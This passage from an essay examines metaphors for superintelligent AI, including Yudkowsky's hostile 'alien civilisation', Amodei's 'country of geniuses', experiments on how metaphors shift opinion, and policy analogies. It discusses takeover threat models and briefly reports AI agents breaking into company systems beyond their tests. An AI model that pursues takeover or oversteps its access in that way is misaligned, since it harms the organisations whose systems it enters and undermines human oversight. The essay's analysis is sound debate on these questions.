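where the sum covers every situation *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is how well the mind can expect to do in that situation, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Simple situations therefore count for more, and one whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all possible worlds may not be the right measure for ours.

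Even this score does not settle how far apart two minds are. It runs from 0 to 1, and Hutter points out that replacing a score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) would not change the order of any two minds. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal on the first scale but become 100 and 1,000 on the second. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but notes that a tiny advantage might decide the outcome between close competitors, as in a sprint.

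The lower-bound argument withstands most of these objections because it does not need a unit. It assumes only that a superintelligence is at least as good as the civilisation at every ability a particular task requires. This would rarely happen by chance. If two minds were evenly matched overall and differed at random in ten unrelated abilities, the first would be ahead in all ten only once in 1,024 cases. A superintelligence is by definition superior in very many areas, but the definition allows exceptions, and Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may be much better at some things than at others. Anyone who uses the argument should therefore check that the task does not depend on one of the exceptions.

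Phrases such as "a thousand times smarter" need a unit, and so does Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence if it is to give a number. The imagined civilisation provides one, since fifty million members are twice as many as twenty-five million, and an hour at 100 times human speed contains ten times as much thinking as an hour at 10 times. The civilisation is therefore far easier to calculate with than a mind that thinks better in some way nobody has described. Kelly's list of possible superior minds begins with a human mind that simply answers faster, which he calls "the easiest AI mind to imagine".

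## How the picture shapes judgement about AI

Most people who know of the imagined civilisation probably came across it in a magazine, a video or a news report, without the arguments about speed, numbers and lower bounds. Each version uses different nouns for the civilisation, and words such as "country" and "alien" bring in assumptions that nobody has argued for. Experiments suggest that such words alone have little immediate effect, but that a text full of explicit claims about danger can change people's view of AI in a single sitting.

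### From TIME magazine to the news

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to the development of powerful AI. He told readers to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", not as a bookish thinker who lives inside the internet and sends nasty emails. This civilisation starts out inside computers and finds the creatures around it very stupid and very slow. The article came up at a White House press briefing. Within two weeks, BusinessWorld ran a column discussing Yudkowsky's warning, *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023).

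The TIME article contains three other comparisons: a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. The child and the *Australopithecus* lose mainly because their opponents think better. Yudkowsky relied on more than speed, but a reader who remembers only the aliens will remember a faster opponent.

Arthur Frost wrote the script for the 2024 animated version of "That Alien Message", and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The script never mentions AI. The narrator first calls the people of the smarter Earth "they", then suggests, "Let's put ourselves in their shoes", and soon switches to "we". By the time the prisoners escape, viewers are on their side. One viewer, who assumed the video was about AI risk, was "terrified".

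Frost also changed the numbers. In the script, humans work for a million years while the aliens experience 167 minutes, so the speed-up is about 3 billion times instead of 61 billion. The story is just as effective at a twentieth of the speed, so viewers may be responding to the idea of a large speed-up, not a particular figure. If so, Amodei's factor of 10 to 100 could produce the same feeling while supporting much weaker conclusions.

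Journalists added their own assumptions when they reported Amodei's January 2026 essay, in which he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz described the AI systems as "coordinating flawlessly", but Amodei had written only that copies could work together as humans do. *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described brainpower that would endanger the world "merely by existing", although it also quotes Amodei's condition that the country would have to choose to take over. In its headline, every AI cluster has the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had imagined a single country.

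Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained the phrase "country of geniuses" without the image of a country, describing machines that could build things "autonomously and perpetually", from videos to weapons. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* has a section headed "The 'Country of Geniuses' in a Box", which returns to the image of an AI in a box that Yudkowsky had told readers to avoid.

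Amodei complains in the same essay that some earlier warnings about AI sounded like religion or science fiction. Yet he opens it with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer who has received a signal from space wants to ask the aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". The aliens in this scene are wise elders, while those in the TIME article represent AI and those in "That Alien Message" represent humans.

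Yudkowsky and Amodei also gave very different advice based on similar pictures. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt, whereas Amodei called in January 2026 for limited rules while people gathered evidence on whether stronger ones were needed. Advice based on such a picture therefore depends heavily on what its author adds to it.

### What each noun adds

The copies of an AI model run on a company's computers, in buildings that the local police can enter. But an adviser who hears about a new country will think of spies, treaties and armies, because a country has borders, a government and usually some rivals. Amodei's original phrase made the copies' location fairly clear by putting the country "in a datacenter", but in the national security scenario he asks readers to suppose that it materialises "somewhere in the world".

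This change removes the builder from the story, so the adviser can respond to the country but cannot ask who is making it or whether they should stop. A real adviser in 2026 would have these among their first questions, and would have to ask them about Amodei's own company, among others.

"Alien civilisation" suggests an invasion by a single side. In the TIME passage, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a hostile civilisation, so the picture can't be evidence that an AI would be hostile. Elsewhere in the article, he argues that an AI would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else. Indifference could be just as deadly as hatred, but unlike an enemy, which would seek people out, an indifferent civilisation might leave them alone if it gained nothing by harming them.

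The word "geniuses" makes AI sound more human. Most people think of Nobel Prize winners as curious, a little vain and fairly harmless, and expect them to have families and to disagree with each other. Amodei warns that the geniuses' motives could be very strange, but he still calls them geniuses. Someone who reads "aliens" will probably expect worse motives than someone who reads "geniuses", even if both words describe the same AI system.

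### The same scenario with other nouns

Dennett's method of changing one detail of a thought experiment can also be applied to its wording. Amodei's scenario might be rewritten like this:

> Suppose that in about 2027 employers can suddenly hire 50 million new remote workers. Each is much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and works at least ten times as fast as a person. You are the employment minister of a major state, and you have to decide what to worry about.

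The number, ability and speed are the same as before. The minister will probably think first of unemployment, then of who employs all these workers, and only later of whether they might turn on their employers. Changing the reader from a national security adviser to a minister may matter as much as changing the noun, since the adviser's job is to look for threats.

Two other nouns, "library" and "market", would change the picture more. A library could contain everything that 50 million geniuses would work out in a year, but it could not act. In a market, anyone could buy an hour of a genius's time from one of millions of separate sellers. The table shows how each noun would affect Amodei's five worries.

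| Worry | Workforce | Library | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has hostile aims | Possible, if enough workers want the same thing | Disappears | Some sellers might, but not the whole market |
| Someone uses it to do harm | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A dictator or company uses it to seize power | Remains, if one employer has most of the workers | Weaker, unless one group can keep everyone else out | Remains, if one group controls the market |
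| It causes unemployment or concentrates wealth | Remains | Weaker, because people still do the work | Remains |
| The world changes too quickly | Remains | Weaker, because people have to read and act | Remains |

Misuse is a worry whether AI is compared to a country or a library, so someone who doubts that AI could ever be like a country still has reason to worry about misuse. The library comparison completely removes only the worry about hostile aims, because that worry depends on AI systems acting on their own. The worry may still be justified, since Amodei's definition includes systems that work by themselves for days or weeks, which the library comparison leaves out.

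A market has millions of independent actors but no common purpose. If someone fears a hostile country of geniuses but not a hostile market of them, their fear therefore depends on assuming that the geniuses share a purpose. Picturing a market rather than a country also makes it easier to see that millions of separate decisions can cause a crash nobody wanted.

### Whether one word changes people's minds

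The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both reports gave the same crime figures.

In the first experiment, 485 students read about crime described as either a beast or a virus. Those who read the beast version were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while the others were more likely to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty and poor education. In a second experiment, with 347 people, changing only the word "beast" to "virus" still produced a difference. When asked what had influenced them, people cited the crime figures rather than the metaphor.

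Thibodeau and Boroditsky also let people choose what to find out next, such as facts about schools or about the police. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. If the same is true of AI, someone who reads "country of geniuses" at the start of an article might look for information about weapons and skip the part about jobs. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies.

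Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find this effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a third version of the report that called crime a "problem", and also tested the report without its other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's opinions before as well as after reading. Reading the report increased support for tougher enforcement, and it made no difference whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or a problem.

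The first three of these experiments had roughly 250 participants each, which gave them about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough, and still found no effect.

A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier work, but that the metaphors still influenced people. The disagreement suggests that a single word has a small effect, if any, and that the effect depends on the topic and the exact text.

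### Wording and content in texts about AI

In a more recent experiment on descriptions of AI, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions before and after reading, such as whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace doctors.

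When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of system, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. They point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language.

Another 97 people had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society after reading excerpts from three articles that warn of its dangers. Hou and colleagues calculate that their data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, which may have been modest. People also seemed less confident in safety testing after reading, but some of that drop may be due to differences between the questions asked before and after.

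The result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI, although the articles discussed AI systems that seek power. The civilisation picture is meant to change this belief more often than any other. The sample was small, and a larger one might have shown an effect in either direction.

These results suggest that what a text claims matters more than whether it makes AI sound human. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. The imagined civilisation combines a metaphor with claims that there are 50 million minds and that they work 10 to 100 times faster than people. These claims may therefore influence readers more than the word "country" does.

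None of these experiments tested the civilisation picture itself. The closest thing to a test is the advocate's slow-motion film, which about fifteen people saw in friendly conversations. Researchers could run a proper experiment fairly simply by giving one group Amodei's scenario, another the version about a workforce, and a third the same facts in plain words, then asking all three about takeover, unemployment and regulation. By Steen and colleagues' calculation, about a thousand participants would be enough to detect a small difference.

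### Metaphors in policy

Metaphors might influence governments even if they hardly affect ordinary readers, because officials have to decide which department should handle a new technology and which laws apply to it. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas listed 55 analogies for AI and what each tends to emphasise to policymakers. "Alien" draws attention to deception and minds people cannot understand. "Critical strategic asset" suggests races between states, and "labor substitute" suggests retraining and compensation.

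The list does not include a country or a civilisation of minds, but Amodei's adviser would find most of what they need under "critical strategic asset", and the employment minister under "labor substitute". The entries are Maas's judgements about what each analogy emphasises, and he did not measure how the analogies affect people.

For over a decade, the American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a place to fight in like land, sea or air. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this description helped expand the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. If governments thought of AI as a foreign country, they might similarly leave it to their defence ministries. However, the military may also have favoured the word "cyberspace" because it already wanted a larger role.

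Some people would rather avoid metaphors for AI altogether. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) objects mainly to articles which argue that AI is nothing new because it is like some earlier technology. This objection doesn't apply to the imagined civilisation, which makes AI seem very new. But the picture may still mislead a general audience, as the post warns metaphors can, because we don't understand AI well enough to know which comparisons will hold.

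### Who benefits from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". Those who warn most loudly are often building the technology, and their warnings make them seem indispensable, while governments pay less attention to harms that already exist, such as software that times warehouse workers' every movement. O'Sullivan also complains that leaders describe AI as if it were a natural force, which hides the decisions and investments behind it.

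He does not discuss the country of geniuses, but this last complaint fits it well. In that image the country appears by itself, with no investors and no chance for anyone to vote against it. Quartz made a related criticism, calling Amodei's essay a "positioning statement" for a company competing in the race it warns about.

These criticisms explain why a company might like the story, but they can't show that it is false. A drug company that warns of side effects in a whole class of medicines may be hoping to sell its own, but the side effects may still be real. O'Sullivan accepts that abstract reasoning about superintelligence has clarified questions of control and long-term risk. Since he wrote his essay, AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, so present harms are harder to separate from imagined ones than he suggests.

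Researchers could test his claim that such stories distract people from present harms. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, frightening articles left people with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, which is not obviously good for AI companies. But they did not ask whether people had become less concerned about present harms, such as those to warehouse workers.

### Corporations as superintelligences

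The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks people have lived with superintelligence for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he named corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things no person can do alone. He argued that imagining AI as separate from people leads engineers to build worse systems, because a system without people in the process is less useful and lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

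These institutions are not superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, which requires a collective superintelligence to far outperform any existing system. A corporation also does badly at many things that one able person does well, such as writing a novel or quickly reversing a decision. Weyl is therefore using "superintelligence" in a different sense, and his examples do not show that people could live safely with a civilisation of minds much faster than their own.

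Comparing superintelligence to a powerful organisation is more useful for thinking about control than comparing it to an alien civilisation. People have centuries of experience with powerful organisations whose aims differ from theirs, and have developed courts, audits and elections to deal with them. Someone who pictures aliens may not think of these safeguards. But the safeguards have not always restrained even human organisations, and they rely on judges and voters having time to react, which a much faster civilisation might not allow.

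### The bookish person in a box

Yudkowsky used the alien civilisation to correct the habit of imagining a superhuman AI as one clever person with no hands and no friends. Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* is a good example. Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could understand the cat perfectly and still fail, and Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server might have the same trouble with people.

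But Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. The example is convincing only if the listener forgets that a clever mind can have helpers, which is much harder to forget when imagining fifty million minds with internet access.

Another of Cegłowski's examples is a better challenge to the civilisation picture because it involves an organised group. In the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill large numbers of emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered, and the soldiers failed despite their greater intelligence, better weapons and shared aim. However, Australia had little at stake and soon stopped trying, so the emus' success is weak evidence of what would happen if the cleverer side were determined to win.

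The events of 2026 have made Yudkowsky's correction easier to defend. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, and agents from several companies got into systems outside their tests. AI in use today is already closer to a large, fast workforce with internet access than to a lone thinker in a box. But the alien civilisation picture is flawed because it also implies that this workforce is united and hostile. Imagining millions of fast remote workers who may or may not agree with one another could correct the old habit without adding those assumptions.
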